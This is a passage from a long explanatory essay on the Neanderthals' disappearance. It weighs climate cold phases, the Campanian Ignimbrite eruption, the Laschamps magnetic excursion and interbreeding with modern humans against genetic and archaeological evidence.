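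Some of the cold phases included a Heinrich event, when the ice sheet covering much of North America released vast numbers of icebergs into the Atlantic. As the icebergs melted, they dropped rock fragments that form distinct layers on the sea floor. *A mechanism for reconciling the synchronisation of Heinrich events and Dansgaard-Oeschger cycles* (Schannwell, Mikolajewicz and colleagues, 2024) counts four such events between about 60 and 25 ka. In its simulations, a typical event lasted 1,000 to 1,200 years and raised the sea level by 2.7 to 4 metres. The two that matter most for the Neanderthals are Heinrich event 5, at about 48 ka, and Heinrich event 4, which began at about 40 ka.

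Temperatures in Greenland are a poor guide to the weather in Spain or Bulgaria, so researchers also need local records. Mud in lakes and marshes preserves pollen from the surrounding plants. *Volcanic ash layers illuminate the resilience of Neanderthals and early modern humans* (Lowe, Barton and colleagues, 2012) shows that tree pollen fell sharply at Tenaghi Philippon, an ancient marsh in Greece, around the time of Heinrich event 4. Stalagmites record rainfall and soil conditions, because they grow only while water seeps into a cave from the ground above. Researchers date stalagmites with uranium and thorium, as they do the crusts over the Spanish cave marks, so they don't need the radiocarbon calibration curve.

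### Empty layers and cold phases

Lowe and colleagues describe two versions of the climate explanation. In one, a series of cold phases gradually weakened the Neanderthals until they disappeared at about 40 ka. In the other, their population collapsed during a single severe phase at about 48 ka. The second version cannot fully explain their disappearance, because Neanderthals were still living in Belgium and France several thousand years later.

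In 2018 Michael Staubwasser and colleagues presented detailed evidence for the gradual version. Stalagmites from two Romanian caves showed cold, dry phases from 44.3 to 43.3 ka and from 40.8 to 40.2 ka. The team then looked at sites across Europe for layers with few or no human traces between the last tools of the older industries and the first Aurignacian tools. Along the middle and upper Danube, these layers coincided with the first cold phase. At some sites in northern Spain they coincided with another cold phase between those two, and in the rest of the Châtelperronian area they coincided with the phase from 40.8 to 40.2 ka.

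Staubwasser and colleagues concluded that Neanderthals abandoned these regions at different times as steppe replaced woodland, and that modern humans, who seem to have coped better with steppe, moved in afterwards. Evidence from the cave at Ranis supports part of this. Sarah Pederzani and colleagues reported in 2024 that chemical traces in horse teeth found there pointed to a climate much colder than today's when modern humans were using the cave.

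The match between empty layers and cold phases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three cold phases covered about 2,400 of the 4,100 years from the start of the first to the end of the last. A gap placed at random in that period would have had a nearly 60 per cent chance of falling in a cold phase.

Radiocarbon dates may not be accurate enough for such a comparison either. *High-precision 14C and 40Ar/39Ar dating of the Campanian Ignimbrite (Y-5)* (Giaccio, Hajdas and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of dating the great eruption near Naples. Radiocarbon dating of a charred tree branch buried by the eruption gave an age of 38,500 to 39,000 years on the calibration curve then in use. Crystals from the eruption, dated by the argon that builds up in them as potassium decays, gave an age of 39,850 years, with an uncertainty of 140 years. Calibrated radiocarbon dates for that period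 were therefore about 1,000 years too young, an error longer than the last of the three cold phases, which lasted about 600 years. Researchers have since revised the curve, but a single date can still be wrong by enough to move a layer from a cold phase into a mild one.

Tzedakis, Hughen and colleagues (2007), in *Placing late Neanderthals in a climatic context*, avoided calibration by comparing radiocarbon ages from Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar directly with those from a sea-floor core off Venezuela, which also records the climate swings. Other researchers had linked the cave's youngest Neanderthal date to a Heinrich event, but the core showed that the event came about 3,000 years after that date. The Gibraltar dates now look unreliable, but the comparison illustrates how easily researchers can mistake two separate events for one.

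Even a well-dated layer can make it look as if people visited a cave less often than they did. In cold periods, frost can break more rock from the cave roof, so sediment may build up faster and spread the traces of the same number of visits through a thicker layer.

### Regions that stayed habitable

A stalagmite from Apulia, the heel of Italy, allows a more direct test in one region. In *Speleothem record attests to stable environmental conditions during Neanderthal–modern human turnover* (2020), Columbu, Chiarini and colleagues found that the stalagmite grew continuously from about 106 to 27 ka, so rain and soil never disappeared. They measured oxygen and carbon in 2,659 samples along its length. The oxygen mainly reflects rainfall, and the carbon reflects how much life there was in the soil. After about 55 ka, the carbon values hardly changed, and Heinrich event 4 had a negligible effect.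 The driest time in the record was about 55 ka, and Neanderthals lived in Apulia for another 13,000 years.

Prolonged cold or drought is therefore very unlikely to have killed the Neanderthals of Apulia. Each sample covers between 20 and 175 years, so the record could miss a few terrible years. Neanderthals there might also have depended on groups further north for partners, and suffered when those groups disappeared. Columbu and colleagues attribute the Neanderthals' disappearance to modern humans' better hunting technology, but the stalagmite record provides no evidence about hunting technology.

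Using a habitat model, Degioanni and colleagues found no long-term loss of suitable land in Europe between 90 and 50 ka, but that period ends before the cold phases that Staubwasser and colleagues blame. A total for the continent also doesn't show whether the suitable land was connected or scattered in patches.

Ariane Burke and colleagues looked at this second problem in the 2026 study that found little overlap between the two populations' habitats. They found that modern humans' core regions were better connected to each other than Neanderthals' were. A modern human group in trouble could therefore have reached others more easily, so the same cold phase would have harmed Neanderthals more. However, Neanderthal regions may look isolated partly because modern humans had already settled between them.

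### The Campanian Ignimbrite

Soon after the start of Heinrich event 4, a volcano at the Phlegraean Fields, near Naples, produced Europe's largest eruption of the last 200,000 years. Geologists call its deposits the Campanian Ignimbrite and often use the name for the eruption too.

Marti, Folch and colleagues (2016), in *Reconstructing the plinian and co-ignimbrite sources of large volcanic eruptions*, reconstructed the eruption by finding the simulation that best matched the thickness of the ash at different places. In their simulation, it lasted about 23 hours and sent ash up to 44 kilometres high. About 208 cubic kilometres of ash fell from the air, covering some 3 million square kilometres to a depth of at least half a centimetre. Strong winds carried most of it east, and parts of what are now North Macedonia, Bulgaria and Romania received 10 to 20 centimetres.

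The eruption also released about 170 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, three times as much as the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which caused crop failures as far away as Europe. In the upper atmosphere, the gas turns into fine droplets that block sunlight. Marti and colleagues cite estimates that eastern Europe cooled by 6 to 9 °C and western Europe by 2 to 4 °C.

Supporters of a volcanic explanation stress that the eruption happened when the climate was already getting worse. Fitzsimmons, Hambach and colleagues (2013), in *The Campanian Ignimbrite Eruption*, suggest that the eruption and Heinrich event 4 together may have made conditions harsher than either would have alone. Marti and colleagues estimate that ash temporarily reduced the land available for settlement in Europe by up to 30 per cent. Neanderthals were already few and scattered, so even a short disaster on that scale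 could have been fatal to them.

But the cooling faded quickly. At the rate Marti and colleagues give, it would have shrunk by almost two-thirds each year, so even a drop of 9 °C would have been less than half a degree after three years. They also expect that plants in most areas away from the volcano recovered within about ten years.

*Campanian Ignimbrite volcanism, climate, and the final decline of the Neanderthals* simulated the eruption's effects on the ice-age climate, assuming it released 50 or 200 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The worst cooling and acid fallout lasted one to two years, and the strongest cooling was outside the main population centres in western Europe. The study concluded that the eruption could not explain the extinction by itself, though it could have harmed groups already struggling.

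The eruption also seems to have come too late to explain the disappearance of Neanderthals from France and northern Spain, which Djakovic, Key and Soressi estimate happened at least 600 years earlier. Marti and colleagues even suggest that the ash could have helped some Neanderthals in the southwest by halting the spread of modern humans from the east. But this could have made little difference in France, where modern humans had probably arrived more than 2,000 years before the eruption.

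### Invisible ash at archaeological sites

Ash from one eruption settles at almost the same time everywhere it falls, so archaeologists can use it to work out what came first at distant sites without comparing radiocarbon dates. Far from the volcano, the layer is often too thin to see. Lowe and colleagues therefore sampled the full depth of each sediment sequence, used density to separate out grains of volcanic glass, most less than 0.15 millimetres across, and matched their chemistry to rock from near Naples.

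Lowe and colleagues found ash from the eruption at four caves in southeastern Europe. At three of them, in Bulgaria, Serbia and North Macedonia, it lay above early Upper Palaeolithic tools, which the team attributed to modern humans. The last Middle Palaeolithic tools were well below it. In Haua Fteah, a cave in Libya, the ash fell partway through a continuous series of Upper Palaeolithic layers, and people carried on much as before. The team concluded that the change from Neanderthals to modern humans was under way before either the eruption or Heinrich event 4, so neither could have been its main cause.

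The order of the layers is strong evidence for these sites, but the order is not the same everywhere. At Crvena Stijena in Montenegro, the ash lies directly on Middle Palaeolithic layers, so Neanderthals may have lived there until the eruption. The ash also does not support the team's further conclusion that modern humans were the greater threat, because it can rule out a cause that came too late but cannot show which of the earlier causes mattered.

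Giaccio and colleagues still think that the eruption and Heinrich event 4 changed human history. They averaged the radiocarbon ages of the latest Uluzzian and Protoaurignacian layers, mostly in Italy, and got 34,590 ± 240 years. The eruption's radiocarbon age is 34,290 years, close enough that both industries could have ended with it. At Serino, about 50 kilometres from the volcano, thick ash covers an early Aurignacian camp, and nobody seems to have lived there again. But most archaeologists attribute the Protoaurignacian to modern humans, and many attribute the Uluzzian to them too. If Giaccio and colleagues are right, the people most clearly harmed by the eruption were modern humans, whose population survived it.

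The ash also shows that a Heinrich event brought different weather to different regions. *Identification of the Campanian Ignimbrite in the Dead Sea* reports ash grains more than 2,300 kilometres from the volcano, in sediment from a wetter period, whereas Greece was dry when the ash fell.

### The weakened magnetic field

In 2021 Alan Cooper and colleagues proposed that a weakening of Earth's magnetic field contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. At about 41 ka, the field fell to roughly 10 per cent of its present strength and the magnetic poles wandered. This episode, the Laschamps excursion, lasted about 2,000 years, according to *Wandering of the auroral oval 41,000 years ago* (Mukhopadhyay, Panovska and Garvey, 2025). The magnetic field shields the atmosphere from charged particles, and Cooper and colleagues argued that the weaker field had damaged the ozone layer, let in more ultraviolet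 light and altered the climate.

Modern humans would have needed some protection that Neanderthals lacked. The University of Michigan's *Sunscreen, clothes and caves may have helped Homo sapiens survive* (2025) suggests tailored clothing, shelter in caves and ochre used as sunscreen. Neanderthals also had ochre and lived in caves, so tailored clothing is the most plausible difference.

Picin, Benazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on "A global environmental crisis 42,000 years ago"*, point out that ice cores and sea-floor records show no notable change in climate during the magnetic excursion. If the danger was extra ultraviolet light near the equator, people in Africa should have suffered more than Neanderthals in Europe, but there is no sign of a large-scale effect in Africa. Neanderthals had also survived an earlier excursion, about 114,000 years ago, apparently without serious harm.

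Cooper and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "A global environmental crisis 42,000 years ago"* (2021) that none of this evidence undermined their model, and that researchers should test it with new data. The proposed crisis may still have done some harm to people in Europe, but so far the main evidence is that the dates are close. That is weak support because Neanderthals disappeared from different regions over several thousand years.

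### Earlier cold periods

Neanderthals had already survived worse climates, which is the biggest difficulty for any purely climatic explanation. Picin and colleagues note that the Scandinavian ice sheet reached central Germany during an earlier ice age, which ended about 130 ka, and the coast of Poland during a later cold period, around 70 to 60 ka. Neanderthals seem to have gone through a severe population bottleneck about 65 ka, but they recovered. They had also lived through more than a dozen abrupt climate swings since the last warm period between ice ages.

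Neanderthals had enough time to recover between the later climate swings, so something other than the short gaps must have kept them from recovering. The mild phases between Staubwasser's three cold phases lasted about 1,100 and 700 years. A population growing by 0.5 per cent a year doubles in about 140 years, so it could grow more than thirtyfold in 700 years if there was room.

A better reply is that modern humans were now there to settle the emptied land before Neanderthals could return. Suppose, as an illustration, that each cold phase emptied half of the regions where Neanderthals lived. If modern humans took half of the emptied regions and Neanderthals resettled the rest, Neanderthals would keep 75 per cent of their original regions after one cold phase and 42 per cent after three. If modern humans took all the emptied regions, Neanderthals would keep 12.5 per cent after three. Even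 then, something else would have had to remove the last Neanderthals.

Cold could also have made competition worse without emptying any land. Tzedakis and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating climate might have pushed people south, where more groups would have had to share the same refuges. In northern Europe, where the cold phases were harshest, a combination of climate and newcomers is a good explanation. Abrupt climate change also played a larger role there than elsewhere in Timmermann's simulation.

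The climate explanation works less well further south. In Apulia, Neanderthals disappeared about 3,000 years after modern humans arrived, although the local climate stayed fairly stable. In the model by Banks and colleagues, Neanderthals retreated during a mild phase, when they should have been spreading. If modern humans could replace Neanderthals in good conditions, cold phases may have sped up the replacement in some regions but were not necessary for it.

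## The case for absorption by interbreeding

Neanderthals may have merged with modern humans instead of dying out. If enough Neanderthals and modern humans had children together, and those children had children too, Neanderthals would have stopped being a separate population, but their genes would have survived in the larger human population. Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen, in *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?*, suggest that Neanderthals may have "simply melted together with the human species".

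Researchers now agree that Homo sapiens and Neanderthals interbred, but they dispute whether this happened often enough to explain what happened to most Neanderthals.

### From fossils to the Neanderthal genome

Before anyone could read Neanderthal DNA, the argument depended mostly on bones. *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans* describes the main positions. In the Out of Africa model, modern humans from Africa completely replaced the archaic populations elsewhere. In the multiregional model, archaic populations on several continents contributed substantially to modern ones. In the assimilation model, which lies between these two, modern humans came from Africa but interbred to a limited extent with the people they met.

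Supporters of assimilation looked for fossils with mixed features. In 1998 archaeologists found a child's skeleton at Lagar Velho in Portugal, with a modern chin but short, stocky shins like a Neanderthal's. The child lived more than 10,000 years after the Neanderthals disappeared, and critics replied that it was just a stocky modern child. Fossils from Peștera cu Oase, a cave in Romania, were stronger evidence. Some researchers saw Neanderthal features in them, and *Midfacial Morphology and Neandertal–Modern Human Interbreeding* reports that DNA from one of them later supported the case for interbreeding.

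The first genetic studies suggested that there was little or no interbreeding. Serre, Langaney and colleagues (2004), in *No Evidence of Neandertal mtDNA Contribution to Early Modern Humans*, looked for Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA in early modern human fossils and found none. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* simulated the spread of modern humans into Europe and concluded that the two populations could have interbred successfully at most about 120 times in 12,000 years.

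But both studies relied on mitochondrial DNA, which genetic drift can easily erase. If 2 per cent of the women in a mixed population were Neanderthals, and their maternal lines had no advantage or disadvantage, those lines would have a 98 per cent chance of eventually disappearing.

In 2010 Richard Green, Svante Pääbo and colleagues published a draft of the Neanderthal nuclear genome, assembled from the DNA of three individuals from Vindija Cave. They compared it with the genomes of five living people, from southern Africa, West Africa, France, China and Papua New Guinea. At positions where an African and a non-African differed and one of them shared a newer variant with the Neanderthal, it was more often the non-African. Without interbreeding, the Neanderthal should have matched each of them about equally often.

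Green and colleagues estimated that 1 to 4 per cent of the DNA of people outside Africa came from Neanderthals. *Neandertal Demise*, a review by Villa and Roebroeks, gives a later estimate of 1.5 to 2.1 per cent, based on a better Neanderthal genome. Green and colleagues also found that genomes from China and Papua New Guinea matched the Neanderthal genome about as closely as a French genome did. The ancestors of all three populations therefore probably interbred with Neanderthals before the populations separated, most likely in southwest Asia.

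### How segments of DNA date the mixing

A child with one Neanderthal parent has one complete set of Neanderthal chromosomes. When that child has children, the paired chromosomes exchange pieces, and each later generation cuts the Neanderthal DNA into shorter segments. Geneticists measure these segments in centimorgans (cM). A segment of 1 cM has about a 1 per cent chance of breaking in each generation, so after t generations the average length is roughly

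L = 100 / t cM

After ten generations, the average segment is 10 cM long. After 2,000 generations, or about 50,000 years, it is 0.05 cM, which is very roughly 50,000 letters of DNA.

Geneticists find such segments by looking for long runs of variants that match a Neanderthal genome and are rare or absent in Africa. A single matching variant is weak evidence of interbreeding, because both populations could have inherited it from their common ancestor. A long run is stronger evidence, because DNA from an ancestor who lived more than 500,000 years ago would by now be in much shorter pieces.

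*The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans* (Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2012) used the genomes of living Europeans to date the last gene flow from Neanderthals to between 37,000 and 86,000 years ago, and most likely between 47,000 and 65,000. That is far too recent to fit an early objection to Green's result, which was that the ancestors of non-Africans might have come from a part of Africa whose people were already more closely related to Neanderthals, without any later interbreeding.

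The Neanderthal segments in living people's DNA are so short that small errors in measuring them change the estimated date of the mixing. They are also a poor guide to how long it lasted, and *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* found that it could have continued for hundreds of generations. Genomes from people who lived soon after the mixing are more informative, because their segments had less time to break up. The genome of a 45,000-year-old man from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia gave a date of 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* found still longer segments in a woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, so she probably lived closer to the time of the mixing.

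Two studies in December 2024 narrowed the date further. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues compared the Neanderthal segments in the DNA of 59 ancient and 275 living people. They concluded that nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in people outside Africa came from one long period of mixing, between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

In *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, Arev Sümer and colleagues sequenced DNA from six people from Ranis and improved the genome of a woman from Zlatý kůň. She was a distant relative of two of the Ranis people, although the sites are about 230 kilometres apart. Their ancestors had mixed with Neanderthals about 80 generations earlier, which puts the mixing at 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. The same episode left Neanderthal DNA in all other non-Africans. The team found no sign of later mixing, even though these people lived in Europe while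 Neanderthals were still there.

### Oase and Bacho Kiro

Other early Europeans did have recent Neanderthal ancestors. *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* (Hajdinjak, Mafessoni and colleagues, 2021) reports that three people from Bacho Kiro had 3.0 to 3.8 per cent Neanderthal DNA and a man from Oase (Oase 1) had 6.4 per cent. The average in other ancient and living people outside Africa was 1.9 per cent.

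The longest Neanderthal segment in one Bacho Kiro man measured 54 cM. From all his long segments, the team estimated that he had a Neanderthal ancestor less than six generations back, and that the other two individuals had one about seven generations back. These estimates fit the percentages of Neanderthal ancestry reasonably well. An ancestor six generations back contributes on average one part in 64, or 1.6 per cent, and adding this to the usual 1.9 per cent gives 3.5 per cent.

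Hajdinjak and colleagues suggest that mixing in Europe may have been more common than researchers had assumed. But a recent Neanderthal ancestor does not require very frequent mixing. Everyone has up to 64 ancestors six generations back. If 1 per cent of the parents in that generation were Neanderthals, about 47 per cent of people would have at least one Neanderthal among those 64.

Many of these early Europeans also left few descendants. Geneticists have found no sign that Oase 1's people contributed to later populations. The Bacho Kiro people were more closely related to present-day East Asians and Native Americans than to present-day Europeans. A later person from the same cave, who lived about 35,000 years ago, belonged to a different population and had only 1.9 per cent Neanderthal DNA. So even the modern human groups that Neanderthals joined in Europe mostly disappeared too.

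### Neanderthal fathers and modern human mothers

The X chromosome can show whether mixed couples were usually a Neanderthal man and a modern human woman, or the reverse. Women have two X chromosomes and men have one, which they pass only to their daughters. If all the Neanderthal parents were men, the Neanderthal share of the X chromosome would start a third lower than the Neanderthal share of the other chromosomes.

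In living people, the share of Neanderthal DNA is much lower on the X chromosome than on the other chromosomes. Juric, Aeschbacher and Coop (2016), in *The Strength of Selection against Neanderthal Introgression*, tried to separate the effect of mating patterns from that of natural selection. Their best estimate was that pairings of Neanderthal men with modern human women were about three times as common as the reverse, but they called this "very provisional".

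In 2026 Alexander Platt, Daniel Harris and Sarah Tishkoff studied the DNA that Neanderthals had received from early relatives of modern humans, long before the final encounters. Neanderthals had about 62 per cent more of this DNA on their X chromosomes than on their other chromosomes. They should have had little of it there if the two populations' X chromosomes had worked badly together. The team concluded that it was usually Neanderthal men who had paired with modern human women.

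A single round of mixing can't explain an excess that large. Even if every modern human parent had been a woman, the X chromosome would have started with only a third more modern human DNA than the other chromosomes. Either the preference lasted for generations, or natural selection also increased the modern human share of the X, perhaps because modern human DNA had fewer harmful mutations.

If the Neanderthal parent was usually the father, that would help to explain why nobody alive has Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. However, these fathers' sons would have inherited Neanderthal Y chromosomes, and nobody alive seems to have those either.

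### Mixing with Denisovans

Modern humans also interbred with Denisovans, and more than once. Geneticists measure how closely each archaic DNA segment in living people matches the Denisovan genome from the Altai. Segments from a single Denisovan population should match about equally well. In East Asians, one group of segments matches at about 80 per cent and another at about 50 per cent, so at least two Denisovan populations contributed DNA.

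Ongaro and Huerta-Sanchez's *A History of Multiple Denisovan Introgression Events in Modern Humans* reviews evidence that modern humans interbred with Denisovans in at least three separate episodes, and probably a fourth in the Philippines. Denisovan ancestry is up to 5 per cent in Oceania, compared with roughly 0.1 per cent in mainland Asia and among Indigenous Americans. The Ayta Magbukon of the Philippines have about a quarter more Denisovan ancestry than Papuans.

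The dates are less certain. Two studies found that the ancestors of Papuans mixed with two Denisovan populations, once at about 46 ka and again at 30 or 25 ka, but the studies differ on which population came first. *A high-coverage genome from a 200,000-year-old Denisovan* reports that Oceanians and South Asians each inherited DNA from a Denisovan population that had long been separate from the others. East Asians did not, so their ancestors may have reached eastern Asia by a more northerly route.

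A Denisovan variant of the gene EPAS1 has become very common in Tibet. The gene helps control how the body responds to low oxygen, and the Denisovan variant keeps people from producing too many red blood cells at high altitude, which would thicken the blood. According to *Wide distribution and altitude correlation of an archaic high-altitude-adaptive EPAS1 haplotype*, the variant becomes more frequent with altitude among the peoples of the Himalayas. DNA segments around the gene suggest that the ancestors of East Asians acquired the variant about 48,000 years ago.

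Yet Tibetans have no more Denisovan DNA overall than people in the lowlands, about 0.4 per cent by the estimate in *Introgressive Hybridization and Hypoxia Adaptation in High-Altitude Vertebrates*. A useful gene can spread through a whole population after very little interbreeding, so such genes are poor evidence that modern humans absorbed many Denisovans or Neanderthals.

### Why most archaic DNA disappeared

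There may have been much more mixing than today's share of Neanderthal DNA suggests, because natural selection removed some of that DNA. Neanderthal segments are scarcer near genes than elsewhere, and some long regions, called deserts, contain almost none in anyone. Ongaro and Huerta-Sanchez mention 63 similar regions in Oceanians that lack Denisovan DNA.

These deserts could mean that archaic and modern genes worked badly together in the same person. Another explanation is that Neanderthals had accumulated harmful mutations because there were so few of them. In a small population, chance often outweighs a slight disadvantage. Selection can reliably remove a harmful variant only if the disadvantage, s, is larger than roughly

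1 / (2 × Nₑ)

Juric and colleagues estimated that the harmful Neanderthal variants had an average selection coefficient (s) of about 0.0004. Chance outweighs selection when s is below a limit, which is higher in smaller populations. If modern humans had an effective population size of 10,000, their limit was 0.00005, so selection could slowly remove these variants. Simulations often give Neanderthals an effective size of 1,000, which puts their limit at 0.0005, so the same variants could spread to the whole population by chance. But Neanderthal genomes imply an effective size of about 3,000, which puts the limit at 0.00017. Selection in Neanderthals would then have been weak but still had some effect, and they would have had fewer harmful mutations than those simulations predict.

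Harris and Nielsen (2016) estimated in *The Genetic Cost of Neanderthal Introgression* that these mutations made Neanderthals at least 40 per cent less fit than modern humans. Juric and colleagues calculated that about 7,000 harmful variants together could have made a first-generation child 94 per cent less fit, if their effects multiplied. Neanderthals survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so this figure cannot mean that they had 94 per cent fewer children than they needed. Juric and colleagues point out that fitness may depend on how a person compares with others nearby, and that Neanderthals may have evolved ways to compensate for the harmful variants. The figures are therefore weak evidence that harmful mutations caused the extinction.

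They are more useful for estimating how much DNA was lost. In Harris and Nielsen's simulations, an initial Neanderthal share of 10 per cent could fall to the 2 or 3 per cent seen today. A study of ancient Europeans seemed to confirm this, as it found a steady decline in Neanderthal DNA over the last 45,000 years.

*Limits of long-term selection against Neandertal introgression* (Petr, Pääbo and colleagues, 2019) showed that the method used to measure that decline was flawed. The method assumed that the relationship between Africans and western Eurasians had stayed the same, but the two had since exchanged migrants. In a more direct comparison using two Neanderthal genomes, the decline was no longer significant, although a fall of half a percentage point remained possible.

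Selection could still have removed most of the Neanderthal DNA if it acted early. A child with a Neanderthal parent carries thousands of slightly harmful variants at once. After about ten generations, recombination and mating with other people have scattered these variants among many descendants, and each is too weak to make much difference alone. In simulations by Petr and colleagues that started with 10 per cent Neanderthal DNA, most of the loss came in about the first ten generations. Early genomes from Oase and Bacho Kiro support this, because they already have almost no Neanderthal DNA in the "deserts", the long stretches of the genome where people today have almost none.

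But rapid selection also weakens the idea of a peaceful merger. If the Neanderthal share fell from 10 to 2 per cent, people with more Neanderthal ancestry must have left fewer descendants, and much of the Neanderthal DNA that modern humans absorbed soon disappeared.

### How many Neanderthals 2 per cent represents

Suppose N Neanderthals merge completely with M modern humans and everyone has the same number of descendants on average. The Neanderthal share of the mixed population is then

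N / (N + M)

A 2 per cent share of Neanderthal DNA requires 49 modern humans for every Neanderthal. If selection later removed four-fifths of the Neanderthal DNA, the share started at 10 per cent, which requires only nine modern humans per Neanderthal. Juric and colleagues estimated a starting share of about 3.5 per cent, or 28 modern humans per Neanderthal, but they say this share is almost certainly too low because their estimate leaves out the rapid loss in the first generations.

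Harris and Nielsen think modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals by about ten to one, a ratio that fits a complete merger followed by strong selection. However, the effective population sizes estimated from Neanderthal and early modern human genomes differ by only about four to one. A complete merger at that ratio would produce a population with 20 per cent Neanderthal DNA, and selection would then have to remove nine-tenths of that DNA.

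A bigger problem is that the mixing that left Neanderthal DNA in all non-Africans happened while their ancestors were still a fairly small population. If there were 5,000 of these ancestors, a starting share of 2 per cent Neanderthal ancestry represents about 100 Neanderthals, and 10 per cent represents about 560. That could be all the Neanderthals in one region, but hardly all those between Portugal and Siberia.

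Much rarer interbreeding might be enough to explain the share of Neanderthal DNA in people today. *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans* found that exchanging one pair of people every 77 generations would explain it best. But that model allowed 130,000 years of contact. In the 7,000 years that Iasi and colleagues estimate, the same rate would give only about four exchanges, so the real rate was probably higher.

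Complete absorption in Europe would have left later Europeans with clearly more Neanderthal DNA than they had. Western and central Europe had an estimated 1,500 or so Aurignacian people. If they had absorbed 500 Neanderthals, about a quarter of their descendants' DNA would at first have been Neanderthal, and several per cent would have remained even after selection removed four-fifths of the new DNA. Yet Europeans from about 38,000 years ago onwards had roughly 2 per cent. Living Europeans even seem to have slightly less Neanderthal DNA than East Asians, whose ancestors settled mostly beyond the known Neanderthal range.

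### Dilution over thousands of years

The merger could also have gone the other way, with modern humans joining Neanderthal groups. Andrea Amadei and colleagues (2025) modelled this in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*. In their model, small groups of modern humans keep arriving from a much larger population and have children with the Neanderthals. Neither population has any advantage in survival or fertility, yet modern human genes almost completely replace the Neanderthals' after 10,000 to 30,000 years.

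A simplified version shows how much immigration this takes. If immigrants make up a share m of the parents in each generation, the Neanderthal share after t generations is

(1 − m)ᵗ

For the Neanderthal share of ancestry to fall to 2 per cent in 10,000 years, or 400 generations, immigrants have to make up about 1 per cent of the population in each generation. In a population of 3,000, that means about 30 immigrants per generation. Over 30,000 years, ten per generation would be enough.

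These rates are modest, so the model shows that Neanderthals could have disappeared without violence and without being inferior to Homo sapiens. But absorption at these rates takes 10,000 to 30,000 years, and the overlap in Europe lasted only about 5,000 to 7,000. For absorption to finish in that time, m has to be between 1.4 and 2 per cent. In France and northern Spain, where the estimated overlap was 1,400 to 2,900 years, m has to be between about 3 and 7 per cent.

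Neighbouring bands may well have exchanged that many people, but the model's assumptions are harder to defend. Modern humans in Europe were probably few at first, so there may have been no large population nearby to supply a steady stream of immigrants. The model also leaves out selection. Modern human DNA had fewer harmful mutations, so it might have spread through Neanderthal groups faster than the model predicts.

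### Late Neanderthals without modern human ancestors

Geneticists can check whether dilution happened. A thousand years after it began, Neanderthals should have had about 12 per cent modern human DNA at the slowest rate, and about 55 per cent if m was 2 per cent. They should also have had many long segments of modern human DNA.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues searched the DNA of ten late Neanderthals for segments inherited from modern humans. Four had possible segments, but the longest measured only 0.41 cM. If these Neanderthals had had modern human ancestors within the previous few thousand years, several segments should have been longer than 1 cM. These short segments probably come from much older mixing, or from the common ancestor of both populations. Geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and none had a recent modern human ancestor.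 By contrast, the 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia that are older than 40,000 years all contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous ten generations.

If 17 per cent of late Neanderthals had recent modern human ancestors, the chance of finding none among 16 would be only about 5 per cent. This calculation treats the 16 as a random sample, but many come from a few neighbouring sites in Belgium, and none comes from the Levant, where much more mixing may have happened. People with a lot of ancestry from both populations may also have lived somewhere that archaeologists have not yet searched. Still, the absence of any such person is hard to reconcile with a slow merger across Europe.

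Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest several reasons for the one-sided pattern. Mixed children may usually have grown up in modern human groups, or those who grew up with Neanderthals may have been less likely to survive. Neanderthals were also spread over a wide area, so any mixing may have affected only a few local groups.

If the children did grow up with modern humans, interbreeding could have harmed Neanderthals without changing their DNA. A Neanderthal population that lost 5 per cent of its children this way in every generation would have a growth disadvantage of about 5 per cent, enough for modern humans to replace it within the period of overlap. But those children would also have brought Neanderthal DNA into the modern human population, adding about 2.5 per cent Neanderthal ancestry in every generation if the two populations were equally large. Later Europeans have far too little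 Neanderthal ancestry for this to have continued for long, unless the modern human groups that raised the children died out too, as Oase 1's people seem to have done.

The last Neanderthals of northwestern Europe probably contributed little DNA to living people. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the Neanderthal DNA in living people is slightly closer to the genome from Vindija in Croatia than to that of the woman from Goyet. The difference is statistically significant only when they combine all the living people in their sample, because the two Neanderthals were closely related. Some DNA from Neanderthals in southeastern Europe may survive through relatives of the Bacho Kiro people. If so, it would be more common today in East Asia than in Europe.

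## Earlier modern humans who did not displace Neanderthals

Modern humans lived near Neanderthals several times before 50,000 years ago without replacing them. If modern humans eventually replaced Neanderthals because of something they had always had, such as a better inherited mind, they should have done so in these earlier encounters too. The encounters are only a rough test of that explanation, because most of the cases depend on a few fossils whose dates or species researchers dispute.

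### Apidima and Misliya

In the late 1970s, researchers found two damaged skulls in a block of rock in Apidima Cave, southern Greece. Harvati, Röding and colleagues (2019), in *Apidima Cave fossils provide earliest evidence of Homo sapiens in Eurasia*, reconstructed both on a computer. Apidima 2 has most of its face and looks like an early Neanderthal. Apidima 1 is only the back of a skull, but it is rounded like a modern human's and lacks Neanderthal features. The team used uranium absorbed by the bones to date Apidima 1 to about 210 ka and Apidima 2 to about 170 ka. If that is right, modern humans reached Greece very early, and Neanderthals lived there about 40,000 years later.

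Another team concluded the same year that both skulls came from a single population, intermediate between European *Homo erectus* and Neanderthals. Classifying skulls this old by their shape is also uncertain. On an index that Harvati and colleagues used, two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco fell among the Neanderthals, although many researchers regard them as early modern humans. About 40,000 years separate the two Apidima skulls, so even if Apidima 1 was a modern human, its population could have died out long before the second population arrived.

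A partial jaw from Misliya Cave in Israel looks more clearly modern, but its date is less secure. Discover's *Apidima Skull is Earliest Homo Sapiens Outside Africa, Say Researchers* gives an age of 177,000 to 194,000 years. But Warren Sharp and James Paces argued in 2018 that the measurements on the jaw itself show only that it is more than about 70,000 years old.

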